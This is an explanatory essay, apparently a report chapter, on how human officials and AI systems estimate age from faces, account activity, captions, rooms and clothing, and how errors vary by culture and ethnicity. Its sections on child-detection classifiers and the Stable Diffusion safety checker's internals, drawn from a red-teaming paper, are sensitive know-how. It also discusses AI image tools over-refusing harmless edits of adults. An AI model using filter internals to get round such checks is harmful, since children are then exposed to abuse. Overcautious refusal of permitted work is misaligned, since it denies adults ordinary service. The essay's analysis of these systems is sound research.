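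If officials class a young person as an adult, that person goes into adult accommodation and may be detained. They also lose safeguards such as having a responsible adult at their asylum interview, as *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) explains. They can't appeal the decision and can challenge it only through judicial review, in which a court decides whether an official acted lawfully. Wrongly treating an adult as a child also puts children at risk, because the adult may live among them.

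Officers who assess migrants' ages in the UK already make many mistakes. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that they assessed 1,885 people as adults in the second half of 2025, and that 17% later turned out to be children. Only some of the 1,885 had a full assessment, so the true share could be higher. Novara Media's *‘Racist’ AI Age-Detection Puts Migrant Children at Risk, Charity Warns* (2026) reports that 755 children were wrongly assessed as adults in all of 2025, based on Home Office data cited by the Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity. Officers also use proxy cues, such as height. A boy from central Africa told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that officials thought he was too tall to be 16, put his age at 26 and sent him to live with adults.

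Officers make so many errors that a better second opinion could protect children, but the evidence that face estimates would provide one is poor. *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*, a WIRED article, describes a leaked Home Office evaluation from April 2025, which tested seven algorithms on more than 2.5 million images. The best one showed "substantial deviations" on faces from sub-Saharan Africa, did worse on females and, on average, estimated that 17-year-olds were over 18. The evaluation does not name this algorithm, so its results may not apply to the one the government later bought from Cognitec.

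For Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, journalists analysed NIST's data on Cognitec's system. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data* reports that the system estimated that more than half of West African 16-year-olds were over 18 in all four of NIST's photo collections. Yet in NIST's August 2025 results, Cognitec's algorithm was among the best at Challenge 25, and estimated that only about 4% of West African 17-year-old boys were 25 or over. The two findings are compatible because the first uses a threshold of 18 and the second a threshold of 25. Groups A and B show the same pattern, with at least half of their 17-year-olds estimated at 18 or over but very few at 25 or over.

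The harm therefore depends heavily on how officers use the estimate. If they counted it as evidence of adulthood only when it was well above 18, few children would be affected, though African girls would still be at greater risk than European girls. If they took an estimate of 19 as confirmation that a boy was lying, the tool would reinforce mistakes about large numbers of children. The Home Office writes that it can allow a margin similar to the one officers use, and mentions 25 as a common choice elsewhere, but its guide does not set a figure for asylum cases.

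Poor photo quality could increase the errors. Jha reports that, in the leaked evaluation, the system Lighthouse Reports examined classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults when given lower-quality images like those taken at borders. Charities add that war, poverty and a dangerous journey can make a child look older. That is plausible, but neither NIST nor the charities, in their published objections, measured how much these hardships change the estimates. If they do change them, the officer and the algorithm may make the same mistake, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of age than it seems.

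The charities disagree somewhat about AI age checks. The News International's *AI age checks risk 'adultifying' refugee children* (2026) quotes Maddie Harris of the Humans for Rights Network, who calls the method a "cheap process" that would legitimise decisions officials already make. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, accepts that estimates could help with initial decisions but warns of serious risks, according to EIN, an immigration-law information service. Tim Cole, a professor at University College London's Institute of Child Health, told The Independent that the technology was "hideously inaccurate".

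In its guide, the Home Office replies that many critics misunderstand the plan. It says the software does not identify anyone and an officer will always make the decision. It also accepts that accuracy can vary with ethnicity, skin tone, sex, birthplace and image quality, and promises more testing. The News International quotes a spokesperson who presented the trial as part of efforts to make age assessment "more robust and consistent".

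The first part of this reply addresses fears about surveillance and automation, but not the objection about accuracy. Consistency doesn't resolve that objection, because an algorithm can overestimate the same group's age every time. A useful trial would record the officers' judgement before and after they saw the estimate, then compare both with the outcome of a full assessment, which can also be wrong but draws on much more than a face. This would show whether the estimates led officers to correct their mistakes or become more confident in them.

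### Age from account activity

Some services estimate age without asking for a picture. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. It says the system uses the account's age, the times of day when the account is usually active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. When the system is unsure, OpenAI gives the user the version with protections for under-18s, accepting that it will wrongly restrict more adults in order to miss fewer minors.

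The most widely repeated figure for the system's accuracy, reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2026, is that it classified about 12% of minors as adults. This is a false negative rate, so the system would have recognised about 88% of minors, but the figure doesn't measure how many adults ended up in teen mode. If 10% of 10,000 users were minors and the system also misjudged 5% of adults, it would restrict 880 minors and 450 adults, so about one in three restricted users would be an adult. With a 1% error rate for adults, it would be about one in eleven.

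Instagram and YouTube work in much the same way but look at different activity.

| Service | Signals the company has described | How a user can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Account age, active hours, patterns of use, stated age | Selfie or government ID |
| Instagram | Activity on the account, including birthday messages that mention an age | Video selfie or ID |
| YouTube | Videos searched for and watched, account age | Selfie, government ID or credit card |

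Instagram's birthday messages are the most direct of these signals, since a friend who writes "happy 16th" probably knows the user's age. YouTube has to rely more on what users watch, and plenty of adults watch cartoons or gaming videos. All three companies offer face checks to correct mistakes, so errors from the two methods can combine.

### Which signals could vary by culture

NIST measured the differences in face-based age estimates using photographs of people whose ages and birthplaces it knew. Outsiders can't easily run a similar test on account activity, because the companies hold the accounts and often don't know their users' true ages. The following effects are inferences from the companies' stated signals, not measured error rates.

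The hours when children are online probably depend on school calendars. In much of the northern hemisphere, pupils have their long holiday in July and August, while in Australia it falls in December and January. A model trained mainly on American accounts might treat a burst of weekday activity in July as a sign of a schoolchild but give less weight to the same pattern in January. Adults who work nights or study at university could also look like pupils on holiday. A model with enough local data could learn these differences, so the size of the problem depends on whose accounts it was trained on.

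Account age could mislead wherever a service is new. Suppose that in an established market 20% of users are minors, and that 60% of minors but only 20% of adults have accounts less than a year old. Bayes' rule then gives a 43% chance that a new account belongs to a minor. In a country where the service launched six months ago, every account is new, so account age adds no information and the chance stays at 20%. A model that kept the old weight would raise its estimate for every adult there from 20% to 43%.

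Age estimation also fails when adults and minors share an account, because no single age is correct. If a mother and her two children use one ChatGPT account on one phone, the system might restrict the mother or leave the children without protection. Sharing is probably more common where fewer people can afford their own phone, so errors would vary with income as well as nationality.

Even an age stated in a birthday message can mislead a classifier. Under the traditional Korean way of counting, a person is one at birth and gains a year every 1 January, so their Korean age can be two years higher than their international age. A friend who counts that way might congratulate a 17-year-old on turning 19. South Korea adopted international age for most official purposes in 2023, but people may still use Korean age with friends. Families who don't celebrate birthdays would send no such message.

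Slang and second-language writing would matter only if a system analysed what users write. OpenAI's stated signals include patterns of use but don't specifically mention vocabulary or grammar. If a model did use them, it might mistake an adult's short sentences and simple English for a child's, or treat slang from online fandoms as teenage when many fans are in their thirties. A company could test this fairly easily by comparing how often it had restricted adults with verified ages, by language and by whether they were writing in their first language. The test would miss adults who never verified their age, who are likely to include people who were unwilling to send a selfie or had no ID.

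## Judging a pictured person's age from clothing and setting

A face-based age estimator doesn't work when the person in a picture is facing away from the camera, cropped at the shoulders or too small for their face to be detected. Rules about minors still apply to such pictures, so a platform needs other evidence of age.

Amazon's service found no face in 15.5% of the 1,675 images with a child in the dataset that Kireev and colleagues labelled, so no age threshold could catch those images. When the researchers raised the threshold until the detector caught no more children, it flagged the other 84.5%, but it also wrongly flagged 72.1% of the images without a child.

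### Reading the caption

The dataset pairs each of its 10,000 images with a caption, so Kireev and colleagues could test whether the caption made up for a missing face. The pairs come from Conceptual Captions, a Google collection whose captions come from the descriptive text that websites attach to pictures. Google replaced names with general terms, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor".

The researchers gave each caption, without its picture, to the language model DeepSeek-V3 and had it judge whether the picture showed a child. It found 45.9% of the images with a child and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the others. The face-based detector, using the bottom of each estimated age range, found 64.1% and wrongly flagged 5.1%. Flagging an image when either method flagged it raised the share found to 75.3% and the false positive rate to 8.2%. This table groups the images with a child by which method caught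 them.

| | Caption flagged | Caption not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Face flagged | 34.7% | 29.4% |
| Face not flagged | 11.2% | 24.7% |

Captions therefore caught about 190 images that the face-based detector had missed. Combining the methods also produced more wrong flags than using faces alone, because the two methods almost never made the same mistake. Their separate false positive rates add up to 8.4%, and the combined rate was 8.2%. Precision on this dataset fell from about 72% for faces alone to about 65% for the combination.

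Some of the captions the language model missed contained fairly strong clues. One was "group of high school students standing by locker", and another described students sharing their happiness with their teacher. Most people would picture teenagers or younger children. The model seems to have answered no unless a caption explicitly mentioned a child, which would also explain its few false positives.

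Treating "student" as a possible sign of a minor has some basis, because the word can mean a seven-year-old or a doctoral candidate, and some high school students are 18. How strongly it suggests a minor depends on who wrote the caption. Americans routinely use it for young schoolchildren, whom British writers more often call pupils. Japanese usually distinguishes secondary school pupils (*seito*) from university students (*gakusei*), but a system that translated Japanese captions into English before scoring them could turn both words into "students."

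The model also made mistakes when captions used words associated with children for something else. It flagged "loft with twins open to the great room", where "twins" probably means beds, and a caption about a baby bump. Other captions gave no sign that a child was pictured, such as one about a whale washed up on a beach. Kireev and colleagues expect captions to be less useful elsewhere, because this collection's captions were carefully filtered and most captions on the web are messier.

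Newer methods find more children. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 ways of detecting children, including keyword searches, language models, face-based age estimators and models that answer questions about pictures. The best found 94% of the images with a child, and both pictures and captions helped. The most accurate methods also needed a lot of computing power, which matters to a platform that has to check every upload. A detection rate of 94% doesn't show how many adults a method wrongly flags, or whether the missed 6% come disproportionately from particular countries.

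### What the annotators' agreement measures

All of Kireev and colleagues' error rates depend on labels from two annotators, both of them authors of the paper. Each labelled the first 1,000 images alone, then they discussed their disagreements and did the same for the rest. They marked an image "child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in it was under 18. They report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

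κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of images the annotators agreed on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would have agreed on by chance. The annotators still disagreed on 63 images after discussion, so *p*ₒ is 0.994. If each labelled about 17% of images "child" at random, they would agree on 0.17² + 0.83², or 72%, of them. Kappa is then (0.994 − 0.72) ÷ 0.28, or 0.98. The match suggests that the published figure measures agreement after discussion, which is naturally higher than agreement between people working alone.

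Kireev and colleagues conclude that the task is well defined and depends only weakly on personal opinion. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on two co-workers who agreed on the rules and then settled most of their disputes together. They might both mistake a Thai undergraduate in a white shirt for a schoolgirl, while two annotators in Bangkok might agree on the opposite label.

### Rooms

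A room can also suggest who is in a picture. Police who seize a suspect's devices may have far more images than they can look through, and a classifier that sorts the images by setting could help them decide what to view first. Developers can train it on ordinary photographs of rooms, without handling illegal material. For *Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Scene Classification in Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2024), Valois, Macedo and colleagues worked with Brazil's Federal Police to choose eight settings that matter to investigators, including bedrooms, children's rooms and classrooms. They assembled about 400,000 labelled photographs from a public collection.

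*Attention over Scene Graphs* (Barros, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) uses the same photographs but a different method. One model lists the objects in a picture and how they relate to each other, such as a bed next to a window. A second model identifies the room from this list alone. The paper compares this method with LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images.

The table shows how often the models recognised a child's room. It also shows their balanced accuracy, which is the share of rooms they classified correctly, calculated for each type of room and then averaged.

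| Model | Pictures tested | Child's room correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barros and colleagues | Ordinary photographs | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| LLaVA | Ordinary photographs | 52.4% | 77.7% |
| Valois and colleagues | 80 photographs from other sources | 4 of 10 | 77.5% |
| Valois and colleagues | Police material | 28% | 36.7% |

The child's room was among the hardest settings to recognise. The models mostly confused it with an ordinary bedroom, which is understandable because both usually contain a bed, pillows and a window. The object-listing model that Barros and colleagues used has only 150 object labels, which include "bear" but none for toys.

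Accuracy fell sharply on police material, partly because the model had learned to use people as a cue to the type of room. Valois and colleagues explain that their training photographs often showed people in dressing rooms and children in children's rooms, but few people elsewhere. The police images all contained people, mostly children, so a child's presence no longer helped to identify the room.

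Neither study measured how well the categories work in different countries. The test on 80 photographs came closest, because 24 of them were from Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs from around the world. But that is only about three for each type of room, which is far too few to compare countries, and Valois and colleagues did not break the results down by country.

The categories are based on a certain kind of home. "Child's room" combines children's bedrooms, nurseries and playrooms, so a family that sleeps together in one room has no such room. Suppose that 40% of indoor pictures of children in one country are taken in a child's room, compared with 5% in another, and that a classifier recognises 65% of these rooms in both. Looking for children's rooms would pick out 26% of the pictures in the first country and about 3% in the second. An ordinary accuracy test would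 not reveal this difference, because the classifier recognises the same share of the rooms in both countries.

The fixed list of objects could also cause some items, such as a straw sleeping mat, to go unrecognised. Barros and colleagues suggest adding words such as "toy" and "crib", which should help to distinguish children's rooms from other bedrooms but could increase false positives for adults who collect soft toys.

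Even a correctly identified room can be weak evidence of age. Valois and colleagues' model recognised all ten classrooms among the 80 photographs, but adults use classrooms too, at universities and in evening classes. In Barros and colleagues' model, people influenced the "classroom" label more than most of the furniture did. Neither group estimated how often adults and minors appear in each type of room.

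Barros and colleagues also trained their method on police material to judge whether a picture was abusive. Officers ran the object-listing step themselves and gave the researchers only the resulting lists. The model wrongly flagged about 26% of the non-abusive images that contained children. That error rate might be tolerable for choosing which seized files an officer views first, but it would be far too high for automatically reporting family photographs.

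The police collection is also demographically skewed. Valois and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found it shows mostly white children, whereas most reported victims of child sexual abuse in Brazil are black and brown girls. A classifier could do well on this material and still work poorly for many of the children it is meant to help protect.

### How police analysts judge age

Human analysts also use clothing and setting to judge age. In a study by Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021), *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, five analysts from a UK police force independently estimated the ages of children in 99 images from closed cases. The analysts' average estimates across the same images ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 years, and the highest and lowest estimates for a single image typically differed by four to five years.

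Kloess and colleagues measured the agreement with an intraclass correlation, for which 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.63 when the calculation required analysts to give the same age, and 0.73 when it ignored that some analysts consistently guessed higher than others. Most of the children were young, so a disagreement of four years rarely affected whether someone was judged to be under 18, which is all that the analysts normally have to decide. The analysts told the researchers that people who look between 16 and 20 are much harder to judge, and at those ages a four-year disagreement could easily change the answer.

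In interviews, the analysts said they looked at faces, body proportions, childlike clothing, and a person's size relative to a chair or a nearby adult. Make-up, adult clothing and professional-looking photography made them less certain. In an earlier study by the same researchers, police staff who did not do this work every day relied more on the background and on details such as file names. Less experienced reviewers may therefore depend more on the cues most likely to vary in meaning between cultures.

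All five analysts found boys and non-White children harder to judge. One thought this was probably because most of the images they see show White girls. Another said that people from Thailand and Cambodia are generally smaller than Westerners. An analyst who corrects for this could mistake a Thai child for a small adult, but without the correction could mistake a small Thai adult for a child. The interviews show how confident the analysts felt, but the study can't establish how accurate they were because it did not compare their estimates with the children's actual ages or report agreement separately by ethnicity.

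*How old was he* reports more direct evidence from two experiments in which ordinary adults estimated the ages of strangers. Their estimates were off by an average of 5.1 years at best, and were less accurate for people of another race. Participants who had more social contact with that group did no better. This casts some doubt on whether familiarity would solve the problem, though social contact is different from practice at guessing ages and learning the right answers.

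Medical training may not help much. Kloess and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which doctors and lay people judged whether young women in photographs were under 18. All the women were adults whose ages were on record. Both groups did poorly, and the doctors, who included paediatricians and forensic pathologists, did no better than the lay people.

Doctors describe physical development during puberty using a scale named after the British paediatrician James Tanner. The scale measures maturity, and people reach the same stage at quite different ages. In a 1998 letter to the journal *Pediatrics*, Arlan Rosenbloom and Tanner warned against using the stages to estimate age, after experts had done so in child pornography prosecutions.

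Kloess and colleagues note that the timing of puberty varies with genetics, nutrition, illness and socio-economic status, and that the average age at which it starts has been falling in Western countries. A conversion based on one population could therefore be wrong for another, or for the same population a generation later. They discuss a proposal that analysts look up the latest figures for a child's apparent ethnic group, but think there are too many images for this to be realistic. Analysts would also have to guess the child's ethnicity from the picture, and children within each group vary a lot.

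### Clothing has not been tested directly

None of these studies measured how clothing affects age judgements in different cultures. The analysts mentioned clothes in interviews, but nobody showed them the same person in different outfits. Kireev and colleagues' dataset includes people whose faces are hidden, so it would be useful for studying this effect, but it does not record clothing or where the pictures were taken. The room classifiers were tested on settings. No published figure appears to exist for how much more often a detector flags an adult in, for example, a Thai university uniform than the same adult in a T-shirt.

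Clothing could affect a detector's age estimate a lot when the face is hidden and only a little when it is clearly visible, or the detector might ignore clothes almost entirely. User complaints aren't enough to tell which is true, because a tool that refuses to edit a picture of a woman in uniform may be reacting to her face.

Clothes can also be evidence that someone is an adult. In Japan, many young women wear a *furisode*, a long-sleeved kimono, to their coming-of-age ceremony, which most towns hold for people turning 20. An observer who knew the custom would be more confident that a young-looking woman pictured at the ceremony was an adult. A classifier trained on few Japanese pictures could miss this evidence and wrongly flag her. Research on clothing cues would therefore need to cover garments that suggest adulthood as well as childhood.

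### When the law asks how old someone looks

When an adult is wrongly judged to look under 18, proof of age such as a passport does not always settle the matter, because in some cases the legal test is how old the person appears to be.

The Protection of Children Act 1978, which applies in England and Wales, sets different tests of age for photographs and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs but were made by computer graphics or in some other way. The person in an indecent photograph counts as a child if "it appears from the evidence as a whole", which can include a birth certificate, that they were under 18 at the time. A pseudo-photograph counts as showing a child if that is the impression it conveys, or if that is the "predominant impression" even though some of the physical characteristics are an adult's.

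The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 uses a very similar test for certain drawings and other images that do not look like photographs. An impression test makes sense for invented people because they have no date of birth. It also matters when software generates a realistic image from a photo of a real adult. If the new image is indecent and gives the impression of a child, the law still covers it, even if the woman in the original photo is 24 and can prove it.

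The 1978 Act applies to indecent images, and the 2009 offence is limited to pornographic images that meet several further conditions. Brightening a holiday photo breaks neither law, however young the person looks. A company that refuses such an edit is applying a test of apparent age much more broadly than these laws require, though it may have sensible reasons, such as not wanting to run a separate age check for every kind of edit.

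Neither Act specifies whose impression counts, and in practice the magistrates or jury decide. In *R v Land*, a case about photographs, the Court of Appeal held that jurors were as well placed as an expert to judge whether someone was a child. The study of doctors and lay people gives this some support, although both groups were bad at the task. The test for pseudo-photographs concerns the impression the image conveys, so a uniform or a child's bedroom could plausibly contribute to it. An English jury might then associate clothes with childhood that people in the country where they are worn would associate with university students.

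Because a case may go to trial, the analysts Kloess and colleagues interviewed also consider whether a jury would be confident that a picture shows a child. If they are unsure, they leave the picture out of the confirmed cases or mark it as borderline for other reviewers. Since they find non-White children harder to judge, they may confirm fewer pictures of them, though later reviewers could correct some of the omissions. An image tool that refuses whenever its age estimate is uncertain makes the opposite mistake, treating some adults as children. If its estimates are also less certain for non-White people, it will wrongly refuse more pictures of non-White adults.

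## Choosing the cut-off for possible minors

Flagging a picture may be the better choice even when a classifier gives it only a 10% chance of showing a minor. Most of these flags will be mistakes, but refusing to edit a picture of an adult normally does far less harm than helping someone misuse a picture of a child. A developer who can compare the two harms can work out how low the threshold should be.

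### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a picture shows a minor, *C*fp the cost of a false positive and *C*fn the cost of a false negative. Flagging the picture does harm only if the person is an adult, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*fp. Letting it through does harm only if the person is a minor, so its expected cost is *p* × *C*fn. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × *C*fp < *p* × *C*fn, which rearranges to *p* > *C*fp ÷ (*C*fp + *C*fn).

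If missing a minor is as bad as refusing an adult, the threshold is a 0.5 probability that the user is a minor. If missing a minor is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. A developer who accepts that ratio is willing to refuse up to 20 adults to catch one more minor.

When the threshold is low, a weak cue can decide whether a picture is flagged. Suppose a 24-year-old woman's face and build give a 2% chance that she is a minor, or odds of 1 to 49. By Bayes' rule, a cue that is three times as common among minors as among adults triples those odds to 3 to 49, or 5.8%. This table shows how strong a single cue must be to get her picture flagged.

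| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | How many times as common among minors the cue must be |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 49 |
| 5 times | 0.17 | 9.8 |
| 20 times | 0.048 | 2.5 |
| 40 times | 0.024 | 1.2 |

In the invented country B, many adults wear uniforms, but uniforms are three times as common among minors. If passing a minor's picture is treated as 20 times as bad as blocking an adult's, the woman's picture passes when she wears a T-shirt and fails when she wears her university uniform. If the two errors are treated as equally bad, her picture passes in either outfit.

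A wrongly weighted cue also does more damage. In country A, a uniform is 30 times as common among minors as among adults. A classifier that used this weight in country B would flag anyone in uniform unless the other cues put the odds that they were an adult at 600 to 1 or higher. With the correct weight for B, odds of 60 to 1 would be enough.

Photos of adults can also fail the cut-off because they lack evidence of age. If one in ten people pictured is a minor, a photo of someone's back with no useful cues has a 10% chance of showing a minor, which is above the threshold. To pass, the photo must contain a cue at least 2.2 times as common among adults as among minors. A classifier that doesn't recognise a Japanese coming-of-age kimono would miss this kind of cue.

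The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. A classifier's score of 0.05 may not mean that one in twenty pictures with that score shows a minor, so developers have to check scores against labelled pictures and correct them. Even then, a score could be right on average but too high for one group and too low for another.

The harm from an error also depends on the request and the action the score triggers. Mistaking a child for an adult does almost no harm if a parent wants to brighten a holiday photo, but much more if a stranger wants to change the child's clothes. It could therefore be reasonable to set several thresholds for the same score, with the highest for accusations, where false alarms do the most harm.

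OpenAI has used both refusals and stricter content limits for videos that may depict minors. The *Sora System Card* (2024) describes refusing to turn an uploaded image into a video if a classifier detected someone under 18. When a text prompt called for a minor, Sora could still make the video but applied stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes similarly tightened limits after classifiers detect a "potential minor" in an upload. An adult mistaken for a minor loses less under tightened limits than under a refusal, which helps to justify a lower threshold.

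The rule adds up harms without regard to who suffers them, so a hundred refusals count the same whether a hundred people are each refused once or one young-looking woman is refused a hundred times.

### OpenAI's under-18 classifier

When OpenAI launched image generation built into its GPT-4o model in March 2025, it described a classifier that gives each uploaded image one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. An image with both an adult and a child should get the child label. OpenAI tested the classifier on almost 4,000 images, about half of which showed a photorealistic person.

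| Category | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Either | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |

With a recall of 0.97, the classifier recognised about 1,080 of the images with a child. At a precision of 0.80, it must have labelled about 1,350 images "child", about 270 of them wrongly. Some of the 270 were presumably drawings or other images with no photorealistic person.

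The classifier labelled roughly 185 to 206 of the 919 adults as children, a false positive rate of 20 to 22%. It failed to recognise 206 adults as adults, but it may have missed that some of those images showed a photorealistic person at all. It made that mistake with only about 20 images of people.

More than half of the test images of people showed children, probably a far higher share than in most people's uploads. If one in ten pictures of people showed a child, then out of 1,000 such pictures the classifier would correctly flag 97 of the 100 with children and wrongly flag between 180 and 202 of the 900 with only adults. Precision would fall from 0.80 to about 0.33.

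OpenAI says it tuned the classifier to label borderline cases "child", and acknowledges that the classifier may flag younger-looking adults. This is defensible if one missed child counts as much as 20 false alarms. In the same 1,000 pictures, the three missed children would count as 60 false alarms, for a total of about 240 to 262. The total would be 2,000 if the classifier flagged nobody and 900 if it flagged everybody.

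OpenAI built the 2025 classifier from the under-18 classifier it had made for Sora. The Sora classifier did much better in its own test, and OpenAI's system card from December 2024 gives the counts.

| | Sora, December 2024 | ChatGPT, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic children missed | 34 of 1,589 (2.1%) | about 33 of 1,113 (3%) |
| Realistic adults labelled children | 36 of 1,370 (2.6%) | 185 to 206 of 919 (20 to 22%) |
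| Precision if one in ten pictures shows a child | 81% | 32 to 35% |

OpenAI does not explain the difference. A lower threshold alone can't account for it, because that would have caught more children as well as more adults, and the newer classifier missed a slightly larger share of children. The 2025 test images were probably harder, perhaps because they included more adults in their late teens and twenties. If so, the rate of 20 to 22% applies better to young-looking adults than to adults in general, and the share of wrong flags in everyday use would be lower than the estimated two out of three. The Sora classifier also wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 fictitious images of children, such as cartoons and sketches, which OpenAI's policy allowed as long as they were not sexual.

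Neither test's results are broken down by ethnicity or clothing, so the averages could hide much higher error rates for some groups. In the Sora card, OpenAI acknowledges research showing that age models may systematically underestimate the ages of some racial groups, and promises to understand these biases better "over the coming months".

The classifier could also wrongly flag group photos of adults more often than average, since it is supposed to flag a picture if anyone in it is a child. If it had a 5% chance of mistaking each adult for a child, and the mistakes were independent, it would flag 40% of photos of ten university friends. OpenAI does not report how many people appeared in its test images.

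### What later system cards report

Later cards contain no comparable figures. In September 2025, OpenAI reported how often Sora 2's filters let harmless content through, from 94.6% in tests about self-harm to 99.1% for extremism and hate, but gave no rates for mistaking adults for minors or the reverse.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) mentions several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors but does not give the results. The published test used prompts designed to produce images that break the rules. The filters caught 658 of 685 such images (96.1%) in the standard mode and 406 of 464 (87.5%) in a mode that reasons before drawing.

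The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 covers nine policy areas, none of them specific to minors. On another set of prompts meant to elicit forbidden images, OpenAI found that one of the two new models showed an unsafe image 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The difference was not statistically significant. Neither card reports how often the system refuses harmless requests, so a filter that blocked every picture of a person could do very well on these tests.

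The March 2025 card therefore gives the latest error rates among these cards for telling adults from children. OpenAI now checks images with a safety model that reasons about its policies, so the old rates may not describe the current system. There is a case for keeping some results private, since details of which children a filter misses could help abusers, but that case is much weaker for the share of adults it wrongly flags.

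### Stable Diffusion's special-care concepts

The published code of an older system shows how detecting a possible child can change the threshold for other content. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, came with a safety checker for nudity and sexual content. The checker computed an embedding of each generated image and measured its cosine similarity to the embeddings of 17 fixed concepts. Cosine similarity is higher the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Each concept had its own threshold.

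The checker also compared the image with three "special care" concepts. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) that these three stood for depictions of children and that the other 17 were all sexual or about nudity.

A version of the code from Hugging Face (2023), a company that hosts AI models, gives each of the 17 concepts a score:

score = similarity − threshold + *a*

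Here *a* is 0.01 if the image matches any special-care concept and 0 otherwise. The checker blocks the image if any of the 17 scores is above zero, so adding 0.01 to a score has the same effect as lowering its threshold by 0.01. A comment in Bumblebee, a software library with its own version of the checker, confirms this: "Use a lower threshold if an image has any sensitive concept".

Suppose the threshold for one nudity concept is 0.200 and an image has a similarity of 0.195. The score is −0.005 and the image passes. If the image also matches a special-care concept, the score becomes +0.005 and the checker blocks it.

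The adjustment follows the logic of the cost rule. A missed sexual image is worse if it shows a child, so the checker requires less evidence of nudity. But the adjustment is crude, because an image that barely matches a special-care concept gets the full 0.01. The checker also measures how close the whole image is to a concept, not anyone's age, so clothes or a room could contribute to the match. An adult in a school-style uniform might therefore trigger the adjustment, and the checker could then block the image for a bare midriff that it would accept on someone in a suit. This is an inference from the code, not a measured effect.

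### Minors who look older

A cautious threshold protects a minor only if the classifier estimates a high enough probability that she is a minor. Research on "adultification" suggests that people may fail to see some girls as children. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) summarises studies in which people saw Black children as older and less innocent than White children, and Black girls in particular as more mature than their peers. The studies link these perceptions to harsher punishment at school and by the police.

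Castleman and Korolova tested whether AI models have the same bias. They first asked language models from Meta and OpenAI to rate girls of different races from 1 to 5 on traits such as "mature" and "defiant", repeating each question 50 times. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave Black girls an average of 4.83 and White girls 3.10. Every model except GPT-4o rated Black girls higher. The models also tended to rate Black girls higher on unrelated traits such as "kind", by an average of 0.43 points, compared with 0.62 for the adultification traits, so much of the difference may come from a general tendency to score Black girls higher.

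In a second test, four of the models invented profiles for two girls, one with a name typical of Black Americans and one with a name typical of White Americans, and then decided what happened to each. Each of the four scenarios had 240 prompts. GPT-4o chose suspension over detention 16 percentage points more often for the Black girl than for the White girl. The gap was 14 points for Llama-3.1-70B, and 4 points and not statistically significant for the older GPT-3.5. None of the models was significantly more likely to presume that the Black girl was guilty of an offence. When asked directly, GPT-4o had rated Black girls lower than White girls on the adultification traits, so its ratings poorly predicted its decisions.

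The third test is the most relevant to judging age from pictures. Castleman and Korolova asked four image generators for pictures of Black and White girls aged 10, 14 and 18, and collected 360 pictures from each generator. Then 192 people in the United States, balanced by sex and broad racial category, guessed the ages, and each picture received six guesses. The table shows how many years older the Black girls looked on average. Negative numbers mean they looked younger.

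| Age requested | Meta | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Playground | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 14 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −2.7 |
| 18 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The largest gaps in which Black subjects looked older than White ones were for 18-year-olds, who are adults. Among the younger ages, only two gaps were statistically significant at the 5% level. Meta's generator made 14-year-old Black girls look older than White girls of the same age, while Stable Diffusion made 10-year-old Black girls look younger. So the evidence that image generators make Black minors look older is mixed. Castleman and Korolova also compared how often Meta's generator refused inappropriate requests for images of girls of different races, but found no statistically significant differences.

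The people guessing the ages may have had the bias themselves. Castleman and Korolova take the guessers' high agreement as a sign that this was not a serious problem, but people who share a bias also agree. Still, the results for the four generators did not all shift in the same direction, as they should have if the guessers' bias were the whole explanation.

None of these tests involved a safety classifier. A language model that suspends Black girls more often might still judge their ages accurately from a photo, and an image generator draws people rather than assessing them. The bias would most plausibly enter a classifier through its labels. If annotators guess that Black girls are older than they are, a model trained on those guesses will learn to do the same and fail to recognize more of them as minors. The evidence is more direct for age estimates based on faces. Several of the algorithms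 that NIST tested judged 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or over much more often than 17-year-old girls born in East Europe.

In the Sora card, OpenAI acknowledged the opposite bias, that age models underestimate the ages of some racial groups. The same classifier can overestimate some people's ages and underestimate others'. Suppose it gives a 16-year-old Black girl a 0.035 probability of being a minor, because it overestimates her age, and gives a 26-year-old woman from another group 0.04, because it underestimates hers. A threshold of 0.048 misses the girl. Any threshold low enough to catch her, such as 0.03, also flags the woman, unless the developer uses separate thresholds for different groups.

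## Skin and feminine appearance as signs of sexual content

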